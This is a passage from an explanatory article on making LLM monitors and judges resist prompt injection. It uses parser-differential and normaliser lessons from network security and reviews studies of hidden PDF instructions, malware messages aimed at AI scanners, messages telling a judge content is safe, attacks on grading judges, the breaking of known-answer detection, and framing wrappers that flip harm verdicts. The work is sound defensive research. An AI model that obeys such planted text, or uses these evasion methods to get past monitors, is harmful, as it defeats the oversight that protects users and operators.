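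Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular commercial detectors and found them all vulnerable to every class of attack they tried. The detectors were also "fail-open", meaning that traffic kept flowing if the detector crashed. An AI monitor has the same flaw if the application delivers an email whenever the monitor takes too long to answer.

In their technical report, Sassaman and colleagues conclude from this history that a developer who guards a weak program with a monitor that imitates its input handling has probably exchanged one undecidable problem for another. The developer now has to establish that the monitor and the program compute the same thing, instead of deciding whether an input is valid. They add that making a detector's model of behaviour more elaborate makes it less reliable, because it is harder to show that the model is equivalent to the real program.

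That last point may not apply directly to AI monitors, because in the email contest the LLM judge missed far fewer attacks than the much simpler text classifiers did.

### Removing the ambiguity before anyone reads the message

Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, in *Network Intrusion Detection* (2001), looked for a remedy that did not require the detector to predict every machine's behaviour. They illustrate the problem with an attacker who sends two conflicting copies of each letter in a four-letter word:

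| | 1st letter | 2nd letter | 3rd letter | 4th letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | n | o | c | t |
| Second copy | r | i | o | e |

The word could be "nice" or "root" (the name of the administrator's account on many systems), depending on which copies the receiving machine keeps. The detector could analyse every possible reading, but four ambiguous letters already give 2⁴ = 16 readings, and 20 would give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. It could instead keep a database of how each machine on the network behaves, which would be an immense task at a large site. A detector on every machine could read exactly what that machine reads, but this is more expensive than watching a whole site from a few points.

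Their remedy is a traffic normaliser, a device that all incoming traffic passes through before it reaches the detector or the receiving machine. The normaliser might keep the first copy of each letter and overwrite any later copy that differs. The detector and the receiving machine then both receive "noct". The word is nonsense, but the normaliser does not need to identify which version was the attack or predict how the receiving machine would have resolved the conflict.

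Handley and colleagues found more than 70 such normalisations for the internet's main protocols, as well as an ambiguity that normalisation could not resolve. Some of the changes damage legitimate traffic. For example, each packet carries a limit on how many more network devices may forward it. Raising a low limit ensures the packet reaches its destination, but it also breaks a common diagnostic tool that sends packets with low limits on purpose.

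An attacker can also target the normaliser by trying to fill the memory it uses to track unfinished messages. Because all traffic passes through the normaliser, it can "fail closed" and block whatever it cannot process. This keeps the attack from slipping past but lets the attacker interrupt legitimate connections. Flagging odd traffic as suspicious would not be a good substitute for normalising because, as Handley and colleagues note, ordinary networks carry a fair amount of strange but harmless traffic, including conflicting copies of the same data.

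### How two language models come to read different text

The findings of the LangSec founders and these network researchers suggest where to look for differences in how a monitor and an assistant read text, though neither group was writing about language models.

The tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens before a model reads it, is one place where the monitor's input can differ from the protected model's. Different models often have different tokenisers. Some convert capitals to lower case and remove accents, and some replace any character they do not know with a single "unknown" token, so different words can look identical to the model. Others can represent every possible string of bytes. If the monitor's tokeniser discards these distinctions and the protected model's keeps them, the protected model may receive information that the monitor does not.

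Length is a simpler problem. Some classifier monitors read at most 512 tokens. If an email has 2,000 tokens and the software silently cuts off the rest, the monitor's verdict covers about a quarter of it. The developer can divide the email into overlapping windows instead. With windows of 512 tokens that overlap by 128, five windows cover the email, and any passage of up to 128 tokens falls entirely within at least one of them. But each window is another chance of a false alarm. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag

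1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

of harmless emails of that length.

Monitors can have trouble with instructions split across messages, as network detectors do with fragments. An assistant that summarises the two most recent emails reads both as one input. A monitor that reads each email separately could let through two halves of an instruction, neither of which means much alone. The monitor has to receive the same assembled input as the assistant, including any documents the assistant retrieves.

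Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, includes some that are invisible. One component may remove them while another passes them on. Experiments have shown that altered or invisible characters can get attacks past some monitors. These failures may come from the monitor's poor judgement or from a difference between the text it received and the text the protected model received.

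Databases had a related problem with encodings long before language models. Sassaman and colleagues cite a 2006 PostgreSQL vulnerability involving text in which one character can take up several bytes. A validator that assumed one byte per character could approve a string that the database then read differently, ending a piece of quoted text early. Similarly, a small monitor may treat a passage in an uncommon language or a standard encoding as meaningless, while a larger assistant that receives the same characters can translate or decode it. A normaliser can decode the formats it knows, but it cannot anticipate everything a capable model might work out from a text, as Ball and colleagues showed in their proof using time-lock puzzles.

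### Text that people cannot see

A person often reads the same document as the monitor and the protected model, and documents can contain text that machines read and people do not. White letters on a white page are invisible, but they remain in a PDF's text layer, from which software extracts words. In *Too Easily Fooled?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) put hidden instructions into PDFs containing elementary sums and gave the files to six models from 2024 and 2025. In one test, GPT-4o followed a hidden instruction to judge a correct sum false. None of the models detected the white text in screenshots of two of the files.

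The document therefore had two readings, depending on how the software opened it. A monitor that examines an image of the page may approve a file whose text layer contains instructions for the assistant. This is a parser differential even if the monitor and the assistant are the same model.

Some researchers have hidden instructions in their manuscripts that AI reviewers would read but human reviewers would not see. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding such instructions in 17 preprints, which are papers posted before formal review. The International Conference on Machine Learning then declared that hiding a prompt to get a favourable review was scientific misconduct.

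In November 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reported that Taylor & Francis had retracted a study containing such instructions because it breached the publisher's editorial policies. The hidden text had remained in the study from submission to publication. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reported that the study had appeared in a biomechanics journal and that its authors confirmed they had put the instructions in.

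A rule against hidden prompts makes authors accountable once somebody finds the text, but it doesn't change what the software reads. This gap matters more as conferences adopt such software. Cox, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* that CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction, is piloting several AI-assisted tools for its 2027 review process while humans remain responsible.

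Courts face the same problem. In August 2026, Mike Masnick reported on Techdirt's *prompt injection* page that a plaintiff without a lawyer had hidden prompt injections in court filings. A year earlier, the Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel had warned that an AI tool summarising a brief reads its full text layer, so one side could give the court's software guidance that the judge never sees. Masnick adds that when lawyers tested hidden prompts, some models quickly flagged the text but others did not.

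### Whether to use the same model for both jobs

Using one model as both monitor and assistant removes many of these differences, because both have the same tokeniser and maximum length and can process the same languages and encodings. Similarly, Dejector, a tool that checks database queries, uses PostgreSQL's own parser, so an attacker cannot exploit differences between the checker's grammar and the database's. Sassaman and colleagues mention the drawback that Dejector depends on a particular revision of that parser. A developer who upgrades the assistant's model would likewise have to upgrade the monitor and test it again.

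But a monitor built on the same model as the assistant may share its weaknesses, so a style of message that misleads the assistant may also mislead the monitor. A different model might not have the same weakness, but it brings back the differences in how the two models read text.

The risk depends on how often the assistant and its monitor fail on the same emails. Suppose an assistant would follow 20% of hostile emails and its monitor misses 5%. If the failures are independent, 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% of hostile emails get past both. If the assistant would follow every email the monitor misses, the figure rises to 5%, the monitor's full miss rate. Using the same model for both could therefore let through up to five times as many hostile emails as if the failures were independent.

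Some people go further and argue that a judge must be vulnerable if the model underneath it is. Wang (2026), in *PlanFlip*, provides evidence on this from July 2026. Wang built systems in which one model played three roles: it planned a task, carried out the plan and then checked whether the plan still served the user's goal. False material in the planner's input tried to change the plan. Across nine models and 3,479 trials, Wang recorded how often the checker reported that an attacked plan had drifted or become unsafe. The results for three of the models, none of them recent, differ enormously:

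| Model in all three roles | Goal replaced | Priorities changed | False facts added | False role assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 67% | 40% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Wang counts a flagged plan as a successful attack, so he describes GPT-5 as the most vulnerable of the nine. The same figures are more encouraging for someone choosing a monitor. The attacks substantially changed GPT-5's plans, but GPT-5 flagged most of those plans when it acted as the checker. A model can therefore detect the result of an attack that misled it in another role, and the claim that a judge *must* share the weakness is wrong.

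The results for GPT-4o and Llama look like the shared weakness the claim predicts. Their plans also changed, and the checker approved nearly all of them. Two other AI judges scored the approved plans at an average of 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Llama, compared with 1.00 for unattacked plans. Wang concludes that a checker built on the same model provides no protection against these attacks, and that using different models is a "security prerequisite".

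The evidence does not support such a strong conclusion. One of the two supposedly independent judges was Llama-3.3-70B itself, and Wang reports that both judges marked down the plans that Llama had approved as a checker. If so, the same model could detect the problem when asked a different question. Wang also writes that Llama never caught these attacks when asked to criticise its own plans, but the accompanying table lists detection rates from 30% to 100%.

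Wang's alternative has problems too. A different model writes its own plan from the user's goal, and the system raises an alarm if this plan differs too much from the protected model's. This caught between 80% and 100% of the attacks on Llama, depending on their type. But the second model never read the false material, which might explain its success just as well as its different training does. Two models can also plan the same trip differently, which may be why the method flagged every attacked plan by DeepSeek-R1, although the attacks had not changed those plans at all.

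These trials are also limited as evidence about email monitors, because Wang's checker received the goal, the plan and the results of carrying it out but, by Wang's definition, not the hostile text. An email monitor does receive that text, so it also has to resist any instruction addressed to it, and this has to be measured separately. A developer can conclude from *PlanFlip* that neither sharing the assistant's model nor using a different one determines whether a monitor will catch an attack. The useful figure is the monitor's miss rate on the attacks that work on the assistant, which a developer can measure for both a same-model monitor and a different one.

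### Normalise once and pass on the same text

The network researchers' remedy can remove the differences that arise before either model starts reading, whichever model the developer picks. For an email assistant, it has five steps.

1. **Extract the text once.** One program opens the email and its attachments, chooses between the plain and formatted versions, and produces a single string. For documents that people also read, it can extract words from an image of the page, which leaves out white text. This is slower, and it can introduce recognition errors.

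2. **Put the characters into a standard form.** Unicode can represent "é" as one character or as a letter followed by an accent, and the program should always choose the same one. It should also remove invisible characters that the application does not need. Removing all of them would damage some legitimate text, because Persian spelling and some emoji depend on them. A developer has to decide which languages to support, much as a network operator has to decide whether to keep a diagnostic tool working.

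3. **Check the length against both models.** The program counts tokens with each model's own tokeniser. If the monitor cannot read the whole input, the program divides it into overlapping windows or holds it back. It never cuts off the end silently.

4. **Give both models the identical string.** The monitor and the assistant have different instructions, but the untrusted text should match byte for byte, and the developer can log both copies to confirm that it does. The assistant must not be able to reopen the original attachment or fetch a web page again after the monitor has approved it, because the server might send a different page the second time.

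5. **Reject what the program cannot normalise.** Damaged files, unknown encodings and text that is too long should not reach the assistant, and neither should an email on which the monitor failed to return a verdict. A person can review these cases if the office needs the messages. The notice that tells the user about a rejection should be fixed wording that the developer wrote in advance, since a notice that quoted the email would pass the unchecked text to whatever reads the notice next.

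## Testing whether the monitor obeys the text it judges

A monitor given the same text as the assistant reads everything the assistant will read, including anything the attacker wrote for the monitor. That can include an instruction to report that the email is safe, like the one that fooled the detector in Marco Buono's 2022 example. Attackers already write similar messages for AI tools that look for malware.

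### Malware that carries messages for AI scanners

Programmers download much of their code as ready-made packages from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Attackers upload malicious packages to these registries, and some security companies use language models to find them. Such an AI scanner is a monitor that reads code the attacker controls.

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malware prototype whose author seems to have named it Skynet. The malware contains a message telling AI models to forget their instructions and report that they found no malware. Check Point tried the message on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored it and continued their analysis. Check Point thought the message was poorly written and expects attackers to produce better ones.

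Koi Security found a message in an npm package that posed as an add-on for ESLint, a popular tool for checking JavaScript. The message claimed that the code was legitimate, but the package sent passwords and access keys from the victim's computer to the attacker. The Hacker News (2025) reported in December 2025 that the package had 18,988 downloads and was still available. Koi does not know whether the message fooled any scanner. A simpler explanation for how long the package lasted is that npm did not remove the package after a security project identified an earlier version as malicious in February 2024, and vulnerability databases did not flag the later versions. The message may even have hurt the attacker, because it triggered Koi's scanner.

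The Hacker News (2026) reported that Hades, a family of malware that spread through PyPI packages in June 2026, also carried text telling AI tools to classify the package as safe. SC Media and OSV's *Malicious code in pyphetools (PyPI)* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, instead describe text about weapons of mass destruction, apparently included to make the model refuse to analyse the file. Schneier reports in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* that this text is in a comment, which the computer skips when it runs the program. Researchers at the security company Socket, whom SC Media quotes, said that older detection methods still work, but that the text is a practical trick against "naïve LLM-first triage systems".

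In the same month, SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) described Mac spyware that SentinelLABS links to North Korea with high confidence. The spyware contains 38 fake system messages about problems such as expired credentials and a full disk. SentinelLABS believes the messages are meant to make an AI agent abandon its analysis or cut it short, but it inferred this from their content and did not test whether they worked.

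These cases are good evidence that attackers try to influence AI scanners, but weak evidence that they succeed. The message that Check Point tested did not work, and neither Koi nor SentinelLABS established whether the one it found had worked.

A developer can defend against one of the attackers' two goals without improving the model. If a scanner treats a refusal or an unfinished analysis as "nothing found", an attacker only has to stop it from finishing. Ptacek and Newsham found this "fail-open" flaw in network detectors. The developer can avoid it by letting a package through only when the scanner explicitly reports that it is safe.

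A message written to get a false "safe" verdict is harder to deal with. Stripping comments before the model reads the code would remove the Hades text without changing what the program does. But the messages in Skynet and the ESLint package were stored as ordinary strings in the code, and a scanner that removed all strings could lose evidence it needs. Email has no equivalent of comments, because the assistant may read any part of it.

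### The same attacks with and without a message for the judge

The simplest way to find out whether such messages work is to show a monitor the same attacks with and without a message added. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, did this with three monitors. Two were classifiers, ProtectAI-v2 and Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. The third was an LLM judge, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was asked whether the input contained a prompt injection. Biswas used the probability of "Yes" rather than "No" as the judge's score. Biswas had already set each monitor's threshold so that it would wrongly flag about 1% of a set of harmless prompts.

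Biswas then took about 210 malicious inputs and added a short message to each, telling the monitor that the content was safe.

| Monitor | Missed without the message | Missed with the message | Newly missed | Newly caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 70.8% | 80.9% | 31 | 10 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (86 million parameters) | 55.7% | 4.3% | 0 | 108 |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 68.1% | 18.6% | 0 | 104 |

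The message made the judge worse and both classifiers much better. The judge's rise of about ten percentage points sounds modest, but it understates what happened. The published rates fit a total of 209 inputs for the judge, which gives these counts:

| | Caught with the message | Missed with the message | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Caught without it** | 30 | 31 | 61 |
| **Missed without it** | 10 | 138 | 148 |
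| **Total** | 40 | 169 | 209 |

The message could cause new misses only among the 61 attacks that the judge had caught without it. It changed the verdict on 31 of them, or 51%. This effect is hard to see in the overall miss rate because the judge was already missing most of the attacks. If a judge that caught 95% of attacks lost the same proportion, it would catch only about 47%. This calculation is a reason to measure the proportion rather than a prediction, since a stronger model might lose far fewer.

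Chance is an unlikely explanation. The judge changed its verdict on 41 attacks, and if the message had no tendency to help or hurt, each change would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 31 to 10 would then occur about once in 700 tests. The message may have made the judge suspicious of the ten newly caught attacks, or their scores may have been so close to the threshold that any added text could change the verdict. Repeating the test with a neutral sentence of the same length would help to separate these explanations.

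### Why the message helped the classifiers

A classifier monitor classifies a message addressed to it like any other text. Biswas's message was full of commands and other wording typical of prompt injections, so it raised both classifiers' attack scores. Prompt-Guard-2's average score rose from 0.029 to 0.353 and ProtectAI-v2's from 0.176 to 0.666, while the judge's average score fell from 0.049 to 0.017.

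Another of Biswas's tests, on 339 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, supports this explanation. ProtectAI-v2 wrongly flagged 46% of them and Prompt-Guard-2 flagged 19%, but the judge flagged only 2.9%. The classifiers seem to respond to attack vocabulary even when there is no attack. Biswas therefore describes their improvement as a side effect, not as resistance to the message. An attacker who knows that a classifier will check the text can leave the message out.

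A developer could use this difference by running Prompt-Guard-2 alongside the judge and blocking anything that either one flags. With the message added, Prompt-Guard-2 missed only 9 of the 210 attacks, so at most 9 could have passed both. Without the message, the counts imply that between 55 and 117 would have passed both. Biswas did not test this combination, but the counts suggest that it would discourage attackers from using this message while still letting through many attacks that do not address the judge. It would also produce at least as many false alarms as Prompt-Guard-2 does alone.

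Biswas nevertheless calls the judge the strongest detector overall. On ordinary attack prompts it missed 31.2%, compared with 53.2% for Prompt-Guard-2 and 54.8% for ProtectAI-v2. This seems to conflict with the results above, where the judge missed more attacks than either classifier even before Biswas added the message. The counts in that earlier test match the study's 210 instructions hidden inside documents, which were harder for the judge to detect at its chosen threshold. The classifiers caught more of those attacks partly because they flagged far more documents overall, including harmless ones. Prompt-Guard-2 wrongly flagged 14.5% of the harmless documents and ProtectAI-v2 flagged 39.7%, compared with 0.1% for the judge.

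The monitor that most reliably distinguished attacks from harmless text was therefore also the only one the message misled. Biswas's judge missed a far larger share of attacks than the judge in Abdelnabi and colleagues' email contest. The two studies used different models and attacks, so a developer can't use either to predict how another judge will behave.

Biswas tested one small judge with one message. A developer who repeats the experiment should use the judge and instructions they actually run, try several differently worded messages, and report what share of the attacks caught without each message are missed when it is added. It also helps to add the same messages to harmless emails. If the judge starts flagging those emails, it is responding to the message, which is useful if only attackers write that way but a nuisance if the office's security team sends out examples.

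### Judges that mark or compare answers

Some LLM judges assess the quality of work instead of looking for attacks. They mark exam answers, rank chatbots or choose the better of two programs, and the attacker wants poor work to be rated highly.

In 2024, Jiawen Shi and colleagues published an attack on such judges called JudgeDeceiver. Al Masoud and colleagues describe it as a prompt injection that makes a judge select the response the attacker has chosen. It belongs to a group of attacks in which a program searches for effective text, so the attacker does not have to write it by hand. If *a* is the attacker's response, *b* is a competing response and V is the judge's choice, the goal is to find the *a* that maximises

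P(V = a | a, b)

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, compared attacks of this type with simpler ones. Their test framework, RobustJudge, covers 15 attacks, 8 defences and 13 models. Seven attacks use an automatic search and eight follow fixed recipes. The tasks include translation, summarising, programming, mathematics and general knowledge. Each question had a good reference answer and a deliberately poor one, whose defects the researchers checked by hand. They applied the attacks to the poor answer.

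When the judge had to compare the two answers, an attack succeeded if the judge failed to choose the good one. When the judge had to give the poor answer a mark out of ten, the researchers used a more complicated measure:

net rise = (new mark − old mark) / 10 − (new quality − old quality)

A separate automatic metric provides the quality score, so an attack gets no credit for improving the answer. Li and colleagues counted any net rise as a success.

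A small net rise is enough for an attack to count as successful. If the mark goes from 3 to 4 and the quality stays the same, the net rise is 0.1 and the attack counts, even if the pass mark is 6. An attack can also count as successful without changing the mark. If the added text lowers the measured quality by 0.05 and the judge still gives a 3, the net rise is 0 − (−0.05) = 0.05. The success rates for marking therefore overstate the danger to an operator who only cares whether an answer passes.

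The most effective attack combined several simple recipes. On translation, it succeeded 94.6% of the time when the judge gave marks, but only 51.1% when the judge compared two answers. The second figure is more worrying because each success means the judge failed to prefer a good translation to a poor one. A simplified version of JudgeDeceiver with a fixed template came second among the attacks with fixed recipes. Several of the automatic searches produced attacks that worked badly on other models. An attacker may therefore not need access to the judge's internal workings, although Li and colleagues limited how long the searches could run.

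### Which models and instructions held up

Li and colleagues also compared ten judge models against seven attacks. No type of model was consistently safe, including those that reason at length. These are the average results for four of them when the judge gave marks:

| Judge model | Attacks that produced a net rise | Average net rise, in marks out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-13B | 62.3% | 1.7 |
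| JudgeLM-7B | 76.7% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 92.1% | 2.6 |

The attacks often affected GPT-5, but usually only slightly. With gpt-oss-120B, one attack produced a net rise in the score in 99.7% of cases, averaging 8.6 marks. Of the ten models, JudgeLM-13B had the lowest overall attack success rate, but the rate ranged from 26.7% to 95.8% depending on the attack. All of these models are now old, but it is still useful to know that developers can learn little about the worst case from a good average.

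The judge's instructions mattered as much as the model. When the judge compared translations, one attack succeeded against Mistral-7B 37.5% of the time with plain instructions and 96.3% with a more elaborate set. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same elaborate set reduced the attack's success from 6.7% to zero, while a third set raised it to 73.3%. Li and colleagues then improved the instructions by changing one component at a time and keeping the changes that worked best. The resulting instructions tell the judge to write its own translation before looking at the others. They cut the attack's success against Mistral-7B to 14.2%, but another attack still succeeded 38.3% of the time. A developer who changes the judge's instructions, even to make them clearer, should therefore repeat the security tests.

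Success also depended on the task. Attacks on comparisons succeeded 69.6% of the time for text summaries and about 30% of the time for mathematics, logic and factual knowledge, averaged over three attacks and four judges. Li and colleagues suggest that a judge has firmer grounds for rejecting an answer when there is a definite right one. Flagging hostile emails may be more like judging summaries, since there is no agreed definition of a hostile email to check against, but this is an inference.

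The researchers also tested a commercial judging service from Alibaba Cloud. In the one example they examined, several standard attacks barely changed its scores, but adding long irrelevant text did change them.

### Defences that also reject good answers

Li and colleagues went back to translation to test the defences. Without a defence, between 60% and 66% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the comparison. The last column below shows the share of harmless answers accepted by the three defences that flag suspicious answers, and how well the other defences preserved the judge's normal marks.

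| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Normal behaviour preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Break the text into different tokens | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Flag improbable wording, section by section | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Ask another language model whether the text is an attack | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Flag improbable wording in the whole text | 27.7% | 43.3% |
| Separate instructions and answers with a fixed structure | 59.8% | 84.1% |
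| Mark the answer with delimiters | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Add a warning to the judge's instructions | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| Repeat the instructions after the answer | 63.8% | 92.2% |

The defences that stopped many attacks also disrupted much of the judge's normal work, and the ones that left its work alone stopped few attacks or none. Li and colleagues consider the additional language model the best compromise, because it has the lowest average of attacks let through and normal behaviour lost:

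(27.3 + 33.3) / 2 = 30.3%

This average counts a successful attack and a rejected harmless answer as equally bad, and doesn't account for how common each is. If only one answer in a hundred is an attack, a monitor that rejects a third of the harmless ones will reject 33 harmless answers for every attack it could stop, which most operators would find unacceptable.

The additional language model is also an LLM judge that reads the hostile answer. The attacks in this comparison targeted the model that gave the marks, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the attackers did not adapt to the defences. The 27.3% figure therefore does not show how well the additional model would resist a message written for it. Unless that model has passed the same test, it may also obey the text it judges.

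### Using obedience as an alarm

Known-answer detection is meant to catch hidden instructions by using a model's tendency to obey them. The monitor prompts a language model to repeat a secret, such as seven random letters, and to ignore the text that follows, then appends the untrusted text. If the model returns the secret, the monitor treats the text as free of hidden instructions. Otherwise, it flags the text, on the assumption that the model followed an instruction hidden there.

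Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, cite a 2022 post by Yohei Nakajima for the idea and give a formal version of the rule. Let k be the secret, s(k) the instruction to repeat it, x the untrusted text and g the model that the monitor uses. With ⊕ again standing for the joining of two strings, the monitor

- flags x if k does not appear in g(s(k) ⊕ x)
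- passes x as safe if k does appear.

The method is attractive because the monitor does not need a definition of hostile text, and a program can check the answer by looking for seven letters. The monitor also uses a new random secret each time, so an attacker has almost no chance of guessing it.

But the attacker does not have to know or guess the secret, because the model can read it in the same sequence of tokens as the hostile text. If the hostile text can get the model to return the secret, the monitor will pass the text as safe.

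Choudhary and colleagues used 500 different secrets to test whether a model trained for known-answer detection obeys the text it judges. To rule out cases where the model was just obeying the monitor, they counted a success only if the model returned both the secret and an extra word that the hostile text had requested. The model did this 94.8% of the time.

### Why training shifts the mistakes

When the monitor's model receives an attack, Choudhary and colleagues distinguish two ways it can return the secret:

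- It ignores the injected instruction and follows the monitor's. Call the probability of this e₁.
- It follows the injected instruction, and doing so produces the secret. The probability that it follows the injected instruction is e₂.

An ordinary attack asks for something unrelated to the secret, so only e₁ leads to a miss. An attack designed to produce the secret benefits from both possibilities. If it always produces the secret when the model follows it, the false-negative rate is

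e₁ + e₂

In an invented example, an untrained model ignores 30 of 100 attacks, follows 60 and responds to the remaining 10 in some other way. If the attacks are ordinary, the monitor misses the 30 that the model ignores. If they are designed to produce the secret, it also misses the 60 that the model follows, for a total of 90.

The developer now trains the model to follow injected instructions more readily, so that ordinary attacks will distract it more often. The model ignores only 2 attacks, follows 95 and responds to 3 in some other way. The monitor misses only 2 ordinary attacks, but it misses 97 of the attacks that produce the secret, because it catches such an attack only when the model obeys neither the monitor nor the attacker.

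Choudhary and colleagues say that training to reduce e₁ often increases e₂. A model could avoid this by learning to respond to every injection with something unrelated to either instruction. But it would first have to recognise the injection, and a model that can do that could simply report it.

### What happened to DataSentinel

Yupei Liu and colleagues used this kind of training in their 2025 system DataSentinel to make its model more susceptible to injected instructions. The monitor was almost perfect against existing attacks. Choudhary and colleagues tested the published version, built on the small model Mistral-7B, with attacks designed to make it output the secret.

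They used seven types of injected task, with 600 hostile inputs for each. These are the shares that DataSentinel detected:

| Injected task | Detected |
|---|---|
| Identifying hate speech | 1.3% |
| Correcting grammar | 2.5% |
| Identifying spam | 5.0% |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | 6.3% |
| Finding duplicate sentences | 11.8% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 12.7% |
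| Summarising a text | 53.5% |

DataSentinel did much better on summarising, perhaps because its developers had used that task in training, but it still missed almost half of the attacks there.

The monitor also did little to protect the model. When the injected task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, Claude Sonnet 4 completed it correctly 93.8% of the time without a monitor. With DataSentinel in place, the attack got through and the model completed the task correctly 88.8% of the time. The protected models are old, but the monitor failed before they received the text, so its failure did not depend on them.

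Choudhary and colleagues also ran the same tests on Mistral-7B without DataSentinel's training. The ranges cover the seven tasks:

| | Without the training | With the training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless inputs wrongly flagged | 79–100% | 0–1% |
| Existing attacks missed | 0.8–8.5% | 0% |
| Attacks designed to produce the secret missed | 4.5–11.7% | 46.5–98.7% |

They conclude that the training does not improve robustness, since the untrained model missed few attacks of either kind. That comparison is unfair to DataSentinel because the untrained model also flagged nearly every harmless input, so its low miss rates are little evidence of robustness. The training turned an unusable monitor into one that worked very well against attackers who did not know about it but failed against those who did. Other researchers have also broken DataSentinel by adapting their attacks to it.

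The failure also shows that the same text can affect the monitor and the assistant differently. The two models receive different instructions alongside the text, and an attacker can write text that exploits the difference. Known-answer detection also tests whether input is safe by letting it act on a model, which appears to break LangSec's rule of checking input fully before using it.

### Attempts to repair the method

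A developer could train the model on examples of attacks that produce the secret. Choudhary and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because an attacker can express the same idea in almost unlimited ways. The training would also have conflicting aims, since the model would have to obey injected instructions except when they concerned the secret.

Keeping the wording of the monitor's instruction secret would not solve the problem either. The instruction calls for an answer that does not depend on the text, whereas the assistant's task, such as summarising the text, does depend on it. Choudhary and colleagues argue that an attacker can exploit this difference without knowing the exact wording, and that doing so will become easier as models get better at following instructions.

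The monitor could instead test every continuous section of the text separately, hoping to isolate an ordinary injected instruction from the part that protects it. A text of 1,000 tokens has

1,000 × 1,001 / 2 = 500,500

such sections, so this would take half a million calls to the model for a message of a page or two. Testing only some of them would be cheaper but could miss the important one, and an attacker could write the instruction so that no section sets off the alarm by itself.

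Choudhary and colleagues therefore recommend dropping the requirement that the monitor's model follow injected instructions. The monitor then has to judge directly whether the text contains an attack, as an ordinary LLM judge does. It may still obey a message addressed to it, as Biswas's judge did, but detection no longer depends on obedience, so training the judge to resist such messages does not undermine detection. For stronger detection, they suggest examining which parts of the input a model attends to as it produces its answer, though they did not test this.

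## Testing for wording that changes the verdict without giving an instruction

Wording can still affect the verdict of an LLM judge trained to ignore orders in the text it judges. The judge learns from examples to map the whole input, including tone, layout and stray punctuation, to a verdict, and nothing guarantees that only the relevant parts affect that verdict.

Suppose an attacker wants an email assistant to forward a client list. One version of the email includes a line telling the monitor to report the message as safe. This is a prompt injection, and it fails if the monitor ignores such instructions. A second version makes the same request but opens by describing the message as material for a university course. That description gives no order and does not mention the monitor, so it is evasion without an instruction. It works only if the monitor treats it as a sign that the request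 is harmless. A monitor that resists the prompt injection may still classify the second version as safe.

### The same content in a different frame

In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on judges that decide whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. They took 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals and added a fixed piece of text, called a wrapper, before or after each one, leaving the reply itself unchanged byte for byte. They also ran most of the judges three times on the same unwrapped replies to measure how often a verdict changes when the input doesn't, a rate they call the noise floor.

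Their main measure is the flip rate. Of the replies that a judge classified correctly without the wrapper, it is the share whose verdict changes when the wrapper is added. These are the results for two wrappers on harmful replies:

| Judge | Noise floor | Opens with a token refusal | Opens with a course description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general instructions | 0.5% | 19.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only instructions | 0.5% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
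| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3% | 8.3% | 12.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most judges' verdicts barely changed, but two judges had a serious weakness, and each was most vulnerable to a different wrapper. Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b are both built for moderation, so a developer can't infer from a monitor's purpose whether it has this weakness.

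Having GPT-4o-mini judge each wrapped reply three times and taking the majority verdict reduced the flip rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%. The flips were concentrated in prose. Neither of the two vulnerable judges changed its verdict on any of the 17 replies about malware and hacking under its worst wrapper, but GPT-4o-mini changed 46% of its verdicts on disinformation.

A course description or a refusal arguably adds a claim that a judge may reasonably take into account, so Zhou and colleagues reported separate figures for wrappers that only changed the tone, such as a disclaimer or a moralising remark. These flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. Both rates are small, but several times the noise floor.

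Both sets of instructions were used with GPT-4o-mini, so their results can be compared directly. The general set included an instruction to grade content rather than tone and a warning that a refusal followed by harmful detail is unsafe, but the judge still failed on that case. The shorter set, which covered only harmful content that someone could act on, reduced the flips by a factor of more than ten. A warning in the instructions is therefore weak evidence that the judge will follow it.

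### A verdict as the gap between two scores

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, describe how a small change in wording can flip a yes/no verdict. As a language model reads, it converts the text into long lists of numbers called hidden states. From the last of these, it computes a score for every token it could print next. A judge that must answer "Yes" or "No" effectively compares two of those scores. The gap between them is

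F = z<sub>No</sub> − z<sub>Yes</sub> = (w<sub>No</sub> − w<sub>Yes</sub>) · h + b

where h is the hidden state, w<sub>No</sub> and w<sub>Yes</sub> are the weights the model uses to score the two answers, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The judge answers "No" if F is positive and "Yes" if it is negative.

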